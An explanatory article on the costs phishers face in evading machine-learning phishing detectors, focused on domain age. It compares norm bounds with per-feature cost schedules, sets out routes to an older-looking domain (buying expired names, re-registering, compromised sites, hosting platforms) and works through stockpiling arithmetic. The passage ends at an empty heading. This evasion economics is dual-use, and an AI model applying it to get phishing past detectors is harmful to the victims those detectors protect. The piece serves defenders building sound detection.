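# Attacker costs in evasion analysis: domain age and other features that are hard to change

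## Phishing detectors, evasion attacks and the trouble with treating all changes alike

In a phishing attack, someone builds a web page that looks like the login page of a bank, shop or employer, and collects the passwords that visitors type into it. Browsers, email filters and company networks run phishing detectors, which try to recognise such pages before visitors enter their passwords. The simplest detectors compare each page's address with a blocklist of known phishing pages. Blocklists seldom raise false alarms, but they miss pages that nobody has reported yet. Detectors built with machine learning try to identify unreported phishing pages by their measurable properties.

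Phishers can change the properties that detectors check. They can rewrite a link in minutes, but other changes take months, money or someone else's cooperation. An analysis of attacker costs estimates what each change requires, and how little time, money or help an attacker would need to get a page past a detector that now catches it. Domain age is a useful example because it looks fixed, but an attacker can wait for a domain to age, buy an old one or borrow one.

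### From a web page to a score

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) describes a detector as a pipeline in which a preprocessing step turns a website into a list of numbers and a trained model uses them to classify the site as phishing or benign. Each number is a feature, one measured property of the page. Some features come from the page's address, such as its length. Others come from the HTML, the code that defines what a browser displays. For example, phishing pages often contain many links to other sites, such as the genuine site of the brand they imitate. A third group comes from outside the page, through queries to services such as DNS, which translates website names into machine addresses.

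The feature values used to detect phishing can be very coarse. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing, with thirty features for each. Each feature is −1 if the property points to phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it looks legitimate. For example, URL_of_Anchor concerns the links on the page, and age_of_domain concerns how long the domain has existed. The model classifies each site using only these thirty values.

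Many security models are tree ensembles, which combine a large number of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a feature is below a threshold, that lead to a value at the end of a branch. A random forest averages the values from its trees, while a gradient-boosted model adds them up (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*). A cut-off, which Allagan and colleagues set at 0.5, then converts the resulting score into a label. An attacker therefore only has to get a page's score onto the legitimate side of the cut-off, even if some of the page's features still look suspicious.

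### Domains, registrars, records and certificates

A domain is a name, such as example.com, by which people reach a website. Its holder registers it for a fixed period, and later renews it, through a company called a registrar. The registration record normally contains the creation date, the expiry date and the registrar's name. Detectors can derive two features from this information. Domain age is the time since the domain's recorded start, which depends on the record the detector uses. Registration length is the period for which the holder has paid in advance. A domain's age does not determine its registration length, so a week-old domain can be registered for years ahead and a ten-year-old domain can be a month from expiry.

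A website certificate is a file, signed by an organisation that browsers trust, which ties a domain to a cryptographic key. It lets a browser encrypt the connection and check that it has reached the domain in the address bar. The basic kind, a domain-validated certificate, is evidence that the applicant controls the domain, but not that the applicant is honest. The certificate issuer Let's Encrypt provides them free. For that reason, Allagan and colleagues class the certificate, along with links, forms and the wording of the address, as a surface feature, which a page's operator can change within about a day. They contrast these with infrastructure features such as domain age, traffic and reputation, which depend on time or on third parties.

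### What an attacker knows and can do

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a malicious item so that a trained detector labels it legitimate. The changes to the item's features are called the perturbation. The item must still work as an attack, which rules out some changes that would certainly fool the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a phishing page at "go0gle.com". Changing the address to the real google.com would make the detector label it legitimate, but it would no longer be a phishing page.

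How hard evasion appears depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues define theirs by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. Their phisher wants to get a detectable page past the detector and knows some of the features it uses, but not the model or its training data. The phisher cannot submit trial pages to see the verdict, and so edits the page without knowing whether the changes work. They justify assuming such a limited attacker on economic grounds, because most phishing attempts fail anyway, a page that evades the detector still has to persuade a visitor, and the evasion stops helping once the page is on a blocklist. More determined attackers can do better, and Apruzzese and colleagues cite a successful attack on a browser's built-in detector that took more than 24 hours of constant queries.

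In the study by Allagan and colleagues, the attacker also knows the features and has a rough idea of which ones are hard to change, but does not see the model's parameters or scores. The attacker can only make edits that move a feature towards the legitimate value. However, Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding the lowest-cost evasion assumes unlimited access to the detector's labels. The costs they compute therefore apply to an attacker who searches better than most real phishers could. A less skilled attacker would face higher costs or give up.

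A threat model may also include a budget, the most that the attacker will spend on one evasion. An analyst can also use the threat model to declare a feature immutable, meaning that the attacker is assumed unable to change it at any price. For a feature like domain age, the rest of the analysis can depend on this one-line assumption.

### Why the size of a change is a poor guide to its cost

Most evasion research instead limits the attacker with a norm bound, which caps the mathematical size of the perturbation. δᵢ denotes the change in feature i. Three measures of size are common.

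- The L0 norm is the number of features changed, that is, how many of the δᵢ differ from zero.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … , ignoring their signs.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, the maximum of the |δᵢ|.

Suppose a detector uses two features, the number of links to other sites and the age of the domain in years. A phishing page has one such link and is on a brand-new domain, so its feature vector is (1, 0). Its operator could replace the link, giving (0, 0), use a year-old domain, giving (1, 1), or do both, giving (0, 1).

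| Change | Features changed (L0) | Sum of changes (L1) | Largest change (L∞) | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the link | 1 | 1 | 1 | Edit the page for a few minutes |
| Age the domain by a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | Wait a year, or get an older domain from someone else |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | The year's wait or the older domain, plus a few minutes |

The first two changes are equal under all three norms. In the last row, making both changes doubles two of the three measures, even though the other change adds only a few minutes for an attacker who has already obtained the older domain.

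Changing the units helps only by luck. If the detector measures age in days, a year's ageing has size 365 under the second and third norms. This increases the measured size, as it should, but it also makes one day of ageing count the same as one link, and the number of features changed stays the same. An analyst could rescale each feature until one unit of every feature costs the attacker the same, but that means estimating the costs, which the analyst might as well do openly.

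Rescaling also doesn't account for the direction of a change. An attacker who wanted a younger domain could register one the same day, but one who wanted an older domain would have to wait or buy one. A norm assigns the same size to an increase in age and an equal decrease. Chen and colleagues make the same point about malware, where removing a digital signature from a malicious program is easy but adding one from Microsoft is hard. They also note that costs differ between features, since it costs a spammer less to buy new domain names than to rent new hosting servers.

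Treating all changes alike may also lead defenders to guard against the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues give a small example with four items and two features. A model trained to withstand changes within a norm bound classifies three of the four correctly, and those three stay correct under attacks within that bound. Only two stay correct when the attacker is instead limited by real costs, which make one feature harder to change than the other and one direction easier than its opposite. A model trained to account for those costs classifies all four correctly, with or without an attack. The example was built to make this point, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it does show that a model can pass a norm-based test and still be vulnerable to attacks that are easy in practice.

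Norms make more sense in work on images, where they became popular. There the attacker wants a picture that fools the model but looks unchanged to a person, and a small distance between two sets of pixels is a reasonable stand-in for looking unchanged. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask what that could mean for a fraud detector that uses the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. There is no good way to decide whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and a fraudster who can get $2,000 past the detector has no reason to care. The fraudster does care how much the new phone costs. Norm bounds spare the analyst from guessing at criminals' expenses, but Kireev and colleagues point out that choosing the size of the bound also takes knowledge of the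 domain.

In Allagan and colleagues' main cost schedule, which lists the cost of each allowed change, moving URL_of_Anchor from −1 to +1 costs 2, while the same move for age_of_domain costs 8. Each edit changes one feature by two units, so they are the same size under any norm. A cost of 1 represents a change the operator can make within a day, and a cost of 4 represents several weeks of build-up that depends on others. These costs are judgements about time and difficulty, not market prices, and the fourfold gap may well be too small or too large.

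These ideas date back at least to Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), who treated spam filtering in *Adversarial Classification* as a game in which every feature change has its own cost. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the success is worth. One version of the game already used an infinite cost for changes that the attacker cannot make. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning*, where the attacker learns by sending queries and looks for a message of minimal adversarial cost, the lowest cost at which anything passes. They gave each feature a weight, which they explain informally as the cost of changing it by one unit. Setting every weight to one produces the L1 norm, a case they studied partly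 because it made some of the mathematics tractable. Researchers later discovered that tiny changes to a picture can fool a neural network. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces that research to Szegedy and colleagues and describes how it led to a standard threat model, in which a network counts as robust if it classifies enough slightly altered test items correctly. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers then largely abandoned costs in favour of mathematical distances. Work on security and on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as a bank's transaction log) has since returned to costs, in papers by Chen and colleagues (2019), Kireev and colleagues (2023) and Allagan and colleagues (2026).

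### Changing the numbers and changing the page

A researcher can simulate an evasion by changing a −1 to a +1 in a page's feature vector, but a phisher has to change an actual website. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the first setting the feature space and the second the problem space. The detector routinely converts objects into feature vectors, but converting a vector back into an object is hard because several objects may share one vector and some vectors match no possible object.

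Pierazzi and colleagues list four things to specify about any attack on real objects: which transformations the attacker has available, what the object must still do afterwards, whether it would look plausible to a person inspecting it, and whether it would survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these conditions usually changes more than the attacker intended. In their Android example, an attacker who adds one harmless-looking function call to a malicious app must also add valid parameters and any other code the call needs. Each addition may alter further features, which they call side-effect features and which can raise or lower the detector's score. Even so, using a collection of 170,000 apps, they automatically generated thousands that evaded the detectors they tested, taking a few minutes per app on average.

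They also prove two results that help interpret simulated attacks. A real evasion can exist only if some change to the feature vector succeeds within the allowed limits. The reverse holds if the attacker also has a real transformation for every allowed change to the vector. If a complete search of the feature space finds nothing, then no real evasion exists, provided that the limits on the search were not too strict. If it finds something, someone still has to check that a real page could have those values.

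Apruzzese and colleagues object that this undervalues the older experiments. They distinguish three places where an attacker could interfere: the website itself, the step that computes the features, and the numbers just before they reach the model. Someone who has taken over a device that runs the detector could make a 40-character address register as 20 characters without creating a page that matches. They therefore consider "impossible" vectors realistic for an attacker with that access, though gaining it takes more resources. This seems right, but an ordinary phisher has no such access. A cost schedule that counts a link edit as a few minutes' work applies only to attackers who edit pages, so break-ins need a separate threat model and cost schedule.

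Phishing research has been moving towards tests on real pages. *PhishLang* (2024) contrasts earlier studies, which altered features, with recent ones that alter the page, and its own tests change a site's source code while keeping the layout. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) presents a detector tested on pages whose HTML had been altered with the SpacePhish method. Such tests are more realistic than overwriting feature values, but they cover only changes an attacker can make inside the page, which exclude changes to domain age.

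A phisher with a new domain who wants to present an older one must wait or move the page to a different domain. Moving also changes the text of the address, requires a certificate for the new name, and may bring years of traffic and reputation. Allagan and colleagues add up a separate cost for each feature that changes, so they would count a single purchase that improved age, traffic and reputation as three expensive changes. When features change together like this, evasion could cost less than they calculate.

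## What it takes to make a domain look old

A detector can take a domain's start date from any of several records, some of which reset when the domain changes hands. The same domain can be ten years old in one record and ten days old in another, so an analyst has to know which record the detector uses before estimating what it would cost an attacker to make a domain look older.

### Which date counts as the start

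Domain age is usually counted from the creation date held by the registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .com and keeps the master list of domains under it. In the first of three 2026 posts on re-registered domains, the security company Infoblox explains that ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, requires registries for generic endings such as .com and .xyz to provide creation dates. Many registries for two-letter country endings do not publish them.

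An analyst who lacks a domain's creation date can use passive DNS, a store of past lookups that shows when somebody first asked for the domain's address. Interisle, a consultancy, uses this fallback when it counts phishing domains, according to its *Research Methodology*. The first sighting can come long after registration, because a domain that nobody uses attracts few lookups.

Certificates also give evidence of a domain's age. Issuers enter new certificates in public logs, and a domain must have existed by the date of its first entry. *DarkDNS* (2024) uses these logs to find new domains that are missing from the daily lists available through ICANN, and treats the resulting count as a lower bound. A web archive also records the day its crawler first saved a page from the domain. A domain that has never hosted a website may have no certificate and no archived page, even after ten years.

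Suppose a bakery registered a domain in 2012 and let it lapse, and a stranger registered it again last month. The domain is a month old if measured from its creation date, but could be more than ten years old if measured from its first lookup, certificate or archived page. The creation date shows how long the current registration has run, while the other dates show how long ago someone first used the name. None of them shows when the holder last changed, which a defender would often rather know.

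### Paying for more years in advance

Registration length, the period paid for in advance, is easy to confuse with age because both come from the same record and are measured in units of time. The holder can extend the registration in minutes by paying for more years, up to the registry's maximum term, but this doesn't change the creation date. If a year costs $10, registering a new domain for five years costs $50.

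A defender might still want to use registration length as a feature, because $50 is a lot to spend on a domain that will soon be on a blocklist. But the attacker can get a long registration by paying up front for each domain, whereas age by creation date takes time, unless the attacker acquires a domain that someone else registered earlier.

### Five routes to an older domain

The table compares five ways a phisher could present an older domain. "First sighting" covers the first DNS lookup, first certificate and first archived page.

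| Route | Money | Delay | How the phisher could lose it | Creation date | First sighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a new name and wait | Ordinary fee | The whole age required | Suspension or detection before use | Old after the wait | Old only if the name was in use during the wait |
| Buy a name before its deletion | Sale or auction price | Days, once a suitable name is for sale | Suspension, or a bad history that comes with the name | Usually the original date | Old |
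| Re-register a deleted name | Ordinary fee or auction price | Days, once a suitable name is free | Suspension, or a bad history that comes with the name | New | Old |
| Use a compromised site | The effort of breaking in | As long as the break-in takes | The owner or host removes the page | The owner's original date | Old |
| Use a page on a hosting platform | Often nothing | Minutes | The platform closes the account | The platform's date | Old for the platform's domain, new for the page's own address |

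The second and third routes look alike to a buyer, but the registry records them differently. Infoblox reports that a domain typically keeps its creation date if it changes hands before deletion, but gets a new one if the registry deletes it and someone registers it again. Infoblox uses this difference to count the re-registered names, known as dropcatch domains. It checks each new registration against its history of every domain it has seen, and counts those it already knew that now have a new creation date. Infoblox adds that registration rules are not its speciality and advises some caution about the finer points of its account.

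A re-registered domain would not fool a detector that uses the creation date, but it might well fool one that uses the date the domain was first seen. It could also help with other features, since a lapsed name may still have links from other sites and some of its old visitors. But its history isn't always an advantage. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes buyers who look for expired malicious domains to get the leftover traffic from compromised websites. A phisher who wants a clean reputation would have to avoid such names, and checking a name's past takes some effort.

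A buyer who wants a particular expired domain may have to wait for it. Under most generic top-level domains, the previous holder has one or more chances to recover an expired name before the registry releases it, while some country-code domains allow shorter periods or none. Even after waiting, the buyer may lose the name to a faster bidder. A buyer who only needs an old domain can choose from those already on sale.

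Prices show the same difference. Infoblox once forgot to renew a domain it used internally, and the new owner asked $40,000 for it and later more than $52,000. Other organisations told Infoblox of demands above $100,000. Each of these sellers had a buyer who needed that exact name, so the figures don't show what a phisher would pay for age.

A compromised site has a real history in every record because its owner built one. It is also awkward to shut down. According to Interisle, a registrar can safely suspend a domain that a criminal registered, but suspending a compromised one takes the innocent owner's website and email offline. Interisle therefore recommends asking the hosting provider and the owner to remove the phishing page. How quickly they do so will vary, so a phisher can't count on having the site for any particular length of time.

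A phisher who uses a hosting platform doesn't need to register a domain, because the platform gives each customer an address under a domain it owns. Strutt and Piscitello (2026) note in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that many companies trust the platforms' main domains and therefore every customer page under them. The platform's valid certificate also covers the phishing page. A detector that looks up the age of the registered domain gets the platform's age, so the phisher has changed an infrastructure feature in a few minutes, often for free.

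Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) attributes 256,026 attacks to such platforms between May 2024 and April 2025, or 13% of all those reported. Ten providers accounted for 89% of them, which suggests that a few companies could make these platforms much less attractive to attackers. Compared with the previous year, reported attacks using Google's services fell from 258,347 to 30,703, mostly because of a drop on Blogger, but those using Cloudflare's rose from 10,057 to 43,857 and those using Webflow's from 3,067 to 33,418. Increases on other platforms offset only part of Google's drop, so the total still fell by 44%.

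Cybercrime Information Center's newer *Phishing Activity* counts 432,990 platform attacks in the year to April 2026, up from 202,585 the year before. Phishing as a whole grew just as fast, so the platforms' share stayed at about 10%. The 202,585 figure is lower than the one in Interisle's report, so the two series shouldn't be mixed.

A detector can treat each customer's address as a separate item and ignore the age of the platform's domain. Attackers can then no longer borrow the platform's age, but every honest page on the platform also looks new.

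### What a stockpile costs

An attacker can make a domain look old by registering it and waiting. If a detector accepts domains that are at least 180 days old, an attacker who starts today and wants a single phishing page has to wait six months. Someone who runs phishing as a business can age many domains at the same time, so counting six months for every page overstates the delay.

Take an attacker who uses 10 domains a day and wants each to be 180 days old. The number of domains in stock is the daily use multiplied by the age required:

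stock = 10 × 180 = 1,800 domains

If a registration costs $10 a year, an attacker who wants to use 10 domains a day, each 180 days old, spends $18,000 building a stock of 1,800 domains. During those first 180 days, none is old enough to use. After that, the attacker registers 10 new domains and uses the 10 oldest each day, at a daily cost of $100. Using fresh domains would also cost $100 a day, because each domain needs a year's fee whether it is used at once or after six months.

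Ageing therefore adds very little to the running cost, but it does tie up money. If the attacker could otherwise earn 20% a year on the $18,000, the loss is $3,600 a year, or about $1 for each of the 3,650 domains used in that time. Some domains will also be lost before use, because a registrar suspends them or a defender notices them. Losing a fifth of the stock raises the fees per usable domain from $10 to $12.50, and losing half raises them to $20.

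The assumed fee is probably higher than what many phishing domains cost. Among 25 newer generic domain endings that Interisle examined, 18 offered non-promotional registrations for less than $2 and 24 for less than $6. At $2, the whole stock would cost $3,600. Interisle also found that the endings priced below $2 generally had the most phishing for their size. Price may not be the only reason, because the more expensive European country endings in the comparison often also check who is registering.

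The cost depends heavily on how old a domain must be to pass the detector. The next table again assumes 10 domains a day and a $10 registration fee, and also that renewing costs the same as registering.

| Age required | Domains in stock | Fees paid on the stock | Fees per domain used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 320 | $3,200 | $10 |
| 180 days | 1,800 | $18,000 | $10 |
| 540 days | 5,400 | $71,500 | $20 |

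The 32-day row matches the advice in *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which tells customers to block domains for 32 days after registration. To get around such a block, an attacker has to wait about a month and spend a few thousand dollars, but only once. In the last row, the cost per domain doubles because the attacker has to renew every domain before using it. A threshold just above one year therefore costs the attacker noticeably more per domain than one just below a year, although it would also catch more honest newcomers.

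The speed of blocking also affects the attacker's costs, because it determines how many domains the attacker uses per day. If an attacker wants ten pages live at all times and each page stays useful for one day, the attacker needs 10 domains a day and a stock of 1,800. If each page lasts five days, the attacker needs 2 domains a day and a stock of 360, for $3,600. Defenders who find pages faster make every form of ageing more expensive, even if they don't change the age threshold.

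Registering a domain for five years instead of one adds $40 per domain, or $400 a day for this attacker. Ageing the same domain for 180 days adds about $1 in tied-up money and perhaps a few dollars in losses. Extending the registration therefore costs far more per domain than ageing it, even though the extension takes a minute and ageing takes half a year. A phisher who needs a page tomorrow can afford the $40 but can't make a new registration older at any price. A cost schedule with one number for each feature can describe only one of these two attackers.

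An attacker who stockpiles domains has to choose the names months ahead, a drawback not counted in the arithmetic. Phishers often put a brand or something close to it in the address, as in the toll-payment scams of 2024 and 2025, whose domains contained strings such as "ezpass". Names registered last spring won't suit a brand that becomes a good target this autumn unless they are generic enough to fit any brand, and generic names may persuade fewer visitors.

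### The market in used domains

An attacker who doesn't want to wait for a domain to age can buy a previously registered one, and many are available. In the first half of 2026, Infoblox saw about 65,000 dropcatch domains a day. Roughly 50,400 of them were under generic top-level domains, where they made up nearly a fifth of all new registrations. The share was 24.5% for .com and close to 30% for .net and .xyz.

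These are counts of re-registrations, and most of the buyers may have nothing to do with crime. They include investors who hope to resell, companies recovering names they lost by accident, and security researchers who want to keep a name out of the wrong hands. Infoblox tried to count how many of the domains went into active use but could not, because a domain held for resale often looks like one that is about to host a website. *Used domain names are valuable*, published by the Dutch .nl registry SIDN, adds a reason for buying that is unrelated to age. The new holder may receive email meant for the old one, and can sometimes use it to reset passwords on the old holder's accounts. SIDN found the scale worrying but was not surprised by the pattern.

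The 65,000 also leaves out domains that change owners before deletion, which matter most for a detector based on creation dates because they keep their original date. Several registrars auction expiring domains at that stage, and some of the auction sites let buyers filter the lists by age.

The best evidence on prices concerns one criminal group. Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (August 2026) describes an actor that the company calls Sable Squirrel and links to more than 10,000 domains. Infoblox could price about 160 of the actor's used domains, which had cost more than $430,000 in total. Extrapolating from that sample, it estimates that the actor has spent over $7 million on used domains, a figure that depends on how well the 160 represent the rest.

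These figures don't give a reliable average price for a cost schedule. Dividing $7 million by 10,000 domains gives $700, but the 10,000 include cheap new names that imitate the actor's own streaming brands, and the $7 million doesn't cover those names. Dividing $430,000 by 160 gives about $2,700, but that average includes only the names Infoblox could price, and a few expensive ones could account for much of it. The purchases included domains that once belonged to a General Electric health campaign, a French football club and an advertising company whose old address still receives requests from thousands of websites every day.

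Sable Squirrel also had reasons to pay for more than age. It mainly runs illegal sports streams that lead viewers to gambling sites, so it profits from a domain's existing visitors and good search rankings for as long as the site runs. A phisher whose page may last a few days gets much less from them. An old domain with no visitors and a forgettable name should sell for less, although Infoblox gives no prices for such domains. The case does show that a buyer can get old domains in large numbers and that organised crime can afford them.

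Most of the purchases with known prices went through GoDaddy, a registrar that also auctions domains before they are deleted. Infoblox calls them all dropcatch purchases and says they bring "aged registration history", but it does not say which domains kept their creation dates and which got new ones. Some of the domains may look old in the registry's record, and others only in other records.

Of the domains Infoblox could trace from purchase to first use, 24% were live on the day of purchase, three quarters within a week and 94% within two weeks. A threat model in which an attacker needs months to obtain an old domain is therefore wrong for attackers with this kind of money.

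Sable Squirrel also shows that a domain can be in use while it ages. In November and December 2025 the actor set up about 400 of its domains as control servers for malware, and many had already been earning money as streaming sites for months or years. The attacker in the stockpile calculation paid to keep 1,800 domains waiting, but an attacker with another use for them might age them for free.

### How often phishers bother

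Most phishing domains are new. In its 2025 report, Interisle classes 77% of the domains reported for phishing in the year to April 2025 as maliciously registered, meaning that a criminal registered them for phishing. For the following year, the Cybercrime Information Center lists 2,295,824 of 3,103,438 domains (74%) as maliciously registered. At least 37% of the phishing domains in the 2025 report were registered in bulk, up from 27% a year earlier. Interisle counts a batch as bulk when at least ten reported domains were registered through one registrar, each within ten minutes of the previous one.

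These figures show that phishers can get fresh domains in quantity, but not how many phishers age them. Interisle counts a domain as maliciously registered if a blocklist picked it up within 90 days of registration. It acknowledges that this test misses domains that criminals deliberately leave unused for longer, and says that other researchers allow 150 days. Two further tests catch some of these domains by looking for a telltale word or brand in the name, or for clear signs that the domain belongs to a batch. All three tests miss an aged domain that has an innocent name and no obvious connection to a batch.

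Such a domain is then wrongly counted as compromised, because Strutt and Piscitello consider every phishing domain compromised unless they have determined that it is malicious. The remaining 23% in 2025 and 26% in 2026 therefore mix hacked sites with an unknown number of aged domains. Bought domains probably fall into both categories. A re-registered name has a new creation date and would count as malicious under the 90-day test if a blocklist soon listed it, while a name bought before deletion would look like a hacked old site.

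Interisle cites studies in which a high percentage of maliciously registered phishing domains were used within days of registration, so many phishers evidently find new domains good enough. But these figures reflect what phishers do against present defences. Their behaviour would change if more detectors relied on age, and the stockpile arithmetic suggests that the larger operations could afford to switch to older domains.

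Unit 42 started searching directly for aged domains after the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which the intruders had registered a domain for their control server years before the main attack. In September 2021 Palo Alto Networks launched a detector for "strategically aged" domains, which looks for signs that a dormant domain has become active. TechRadar's *There are more malicious domains online than ever before* and Israel Defense's *Why hackers love old domains* both report that a little over 22% of the domains posed some kind of risk. Israel Defense lists 19% as suspicious, 3.8% as malicious and 2% as unsuitable for viewing at work. These add up to almost 25%, so the categories may overlap.

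According to TechRadar, the 22% is a share of strategically aged domains, a group the detector had already singled out. Only 3.8% of that group was outright malicious. Israel Defense describes the 22% as a share of dormant domains, which makes it sound as if one in five forgotten domains were dangerous. The 22% also does not measure the proportion of phishing domains that had been aged.

An aged domain still stands out if it suddenly receives heavy traffic after years of quiet. In one set of suspicious domains, Unit 42 found that each had produced about 161 machine-generated subdomains, which carried 43% of the burst in traffic. Unit 42 later explained that its existing check on new registrations was not enough. The check examines a domain only when it is new, so it misses evidence that appears later and misses aged or compromised domains altogether.

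Someone who stockpiles hundreds of domains will usually automate the registrations, and Unit 42 built another detector that looks for traces of this automation, such as similar timing in certificate logs and shared servers in passive DNS. A defender who identifies part of a stockpile this way may be able to block the rest before the attacker uses it. The loss rate in the stockpile calculation then rises from a few domains at a time to most of the batch, which makes waiting more expensive. An attacker can make the batch harder to recognise by spreading registrations over time and across registrars, but this means giving up some of the automation that made 1,800 domains easy to manage.

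## Estimating what each feature costs to change

The stockpile calculation covered the cost of changing a single feature, but most detectors use dozens. A cost schedule needs entries for both raising and lowering each one. The attacker pays for actions, such as buying a domain or renting a server, and the features only reflect the effects, so most of the work is finding out which actions change which features.

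### From a feature list to a schedule

An analyst can build the schedule in six steps.

1. List every feature the detector uses, including those that seem too minor to matter.
2. Find out what each extractor, the code that computes the feature, reads. For domain age, that means which record it consults and what value it returns when the lookup fails.
3. List the real actions that would make the extractor return a different value.
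4. For each action, in each direction, record the money, the delay, the revenue the attack would lose and the added risk of detection.
5. Note whether the attacker pays for every page, for every domain or once for a whole campaign.
6. Rank the actions by cost. Keep the expensive ones on the list, because an action that is a poor way to change one feature may change three others at the same time.

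The second step is easy to skip. For example, many country registries don't publish creation dates. If an extractor returns a neutral value whenever the date is missing, a new domain from one of those registries no longer looks new, and the change costs the attacker one registration fee.

The table shows a few entries for phishing, using the same assumed $10 registration fee as before.

| Change | Action | Money | Delay | Lost revenue | Risk of detection | Paid |
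|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer links to other sites | Edit the page | Almost none | Minutes | Little | Little | Once per page design |
| Registration length from one year to five | Pay the registrar | $40 | Minutes | None | Little | Per domain |
| Domain age up to 180 days | Register early and wait | $10, plus losses | Six months, once | Names may not suit later targets | Defenders may spot the batch | Fee per domain, wait per campaign |
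| Domain age up to 180 days | Use a hosting platform | Often none | Minutes | The address is less convincing | The platform may close the account | Per page |
| Domain age down to zero | Register a new name | $10 | Minutes | None | New domains attract attention | Per domain |

The last column can change an entry a great deal. The cost per page is F/n + v, where F is a one-off cost, n is the number of pages that share it, and v is the cost that recurs with each page. Suppose a page design costs $200 to write and each page costs $1 to put online. A phisher who uses the design once pays $201, while one who uses it for 500 pages pays $1.40 per page. An analyst who enters $200 in the schedule is therefore assuming that the phisher builds only one page.

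The number of pages is an assumption about the attacker, so it belongs in the threat model, but defenders can also influence it. If they learn to recognise the design after 20 pages and block the rest, the cost rises to $11 a page.

### Five factors behind a cost

Chen and colleagues give five factors for judging how hard a feature is to change. They relate all five to the attacker's return on investment, since changing a feature can either raise what the attacker spends or reduce what the attack earns.

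- **Economic return** covers spending on things like domains, servers and accounts.
- **Functionality** matters when the feature is part of what makes the attack work. Some websites secretly use their visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, and one detector checks whether a page calls the hashing function needed to mine the currency Monero. Removing the call defeats the purpose of the page. Chen and colleagues add that this holds only if the attacker can't call the function by another name, which again depends on what the extractor reads.
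- **Suspiciousness** applies when a change draws attention. A spammer who sends more tweets than 99% of users may fool one feature and be caught by a much simpler check.
- **Direction** matters because adding and removing can differ in difficulty. Malware authors can easily add software libraries that a program doesn't use, but can't easily remove the ones it needs.
- **The starting item** matters because some attackers begin with something harmless and add the malicious part. A phisher who breaks into a ten-year-old website gets its age without further expense, but has to add the phishing content without making the site look suspicious.

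This list does not include delay. For features like domain age, it is safer to record delay separately than to count it as an economic cost. An attacker does earn nothing while waiting, but treating delay as lost income works badly for someone who needs a page tomorrow.

### A full example from Twitter spam

Chen and colleagues apply these factors to a detector of spam links on Twitter, using data and features from earlier work by Kwon and colleagues. A spam link usually sends the browser through a chain of redirects to a landing page that holds the harmful content. Most of the 25 features describe this chain or the larger group of chains that share addresses with it. The rest describe the tweet and its author.

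Chen and colleagues grade the cost of lowering and raising each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The table groups features with the same grades.

| Features | What they measure | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvgLdURLDom | Average number of domains per server address hosting landing pages | High | Negligible |
| GeoDist | Distance in kilometres that the chain covers | High | Negligible |
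| EntryURLid, AvgURLid | Links leading into the busiest redirect, and into the average address in the chain | Medium | Negligible |
| AvgURLDom | Average number of domains per server address in the chain | Medium | Negligible |
| CntContinent, CntCountry | Continents and countries in the chain | Medium | Negligible |
| CntIP, CntDomain, CntTLD | Server addresses, domains and domain endings in the chain | Low | Negligible |
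| ChainWeight, CCsize, CCdensity, MinRCLen | How heavily the chain is used; size, density and shortest chain of its group | Low | Negligible |
| ChainLen, EntryURLDist | Length of the chain, and distance from its start to the busiest redirect | Low | Negligible |
| CntInitURL, CntInitURLDom, CntLdURL | Starting links, their domains, and landing pages | Low | Negligible |
| AvgIPperURL | Average number of server addresses per link in the chain | Low | Negligible |
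| AvgIPperLdURL | Average number of server addresses per landing page | Low | High |
| Mention Count, Hashtag Count, URL Percent | Mentions and hashtags, and share of the user's posts with a link | Negligible | Low |
| Tweet Count | Tweets sent by the account | Negligible | Medium |

Only three of the 50 grades are high, and two of those concern how landing pages are hosted. Landing pages hold the content that gets a spammer shut down, so spammers usually put them on bulletproof hosting, which tolerates abuse. They save money by putting many domains on the same server, which raises AvgLdURLDom. To lower it, a spammer has to rent more of these servers or run fewer landing pages and earn less. Raising AvgIPperLdURL also means renting more servers for each page. Cheap ordinary servers could change both features too, but their owners would take the pages down more often.

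AvgLdURLDom is a good feature because it measures how much the attacker shares servers among domains, and the attacker can look less suspicious only by giving up the savings from sharing. Suppose a bulletproof server costs $100 a month and hosts 50 domains, at $2 each. Hosting only five domains per server would require ten servers and raise the cost per domain to $20.

Lowering GeoDist gets the third high grade. Spammers often use compromised machines, so they have little control over how far apart the machines are. Harmless chains mostly stay within one or two countries. To imitate them, a spammer would need to buy more expensive machines that are close together.

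Chen and colleagues grade the account features by how suspicious a change would make the account look. A tweet can hold only a limited number of mentions and hashtags, and the share of posts with links can't exceed 100%, but an account can send any number of tweets. They give Tweet Count a medium cost to raise because a simple filter can easily catch an account with an extreme total.

A high grade protects the detector only if the attacker wants to move the feature in the direction graded as hard. If a model treats many server addresses per landing page as a sign of spam, the spammer will want to lower AvgIPperLdURL, which is easy. The grades are also expert judgements based on plausible reasons. Chen and colleagues didn't collect prices for the 25 features, and another expert might well move some up or down a grade.

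### Ranks, days and dollars

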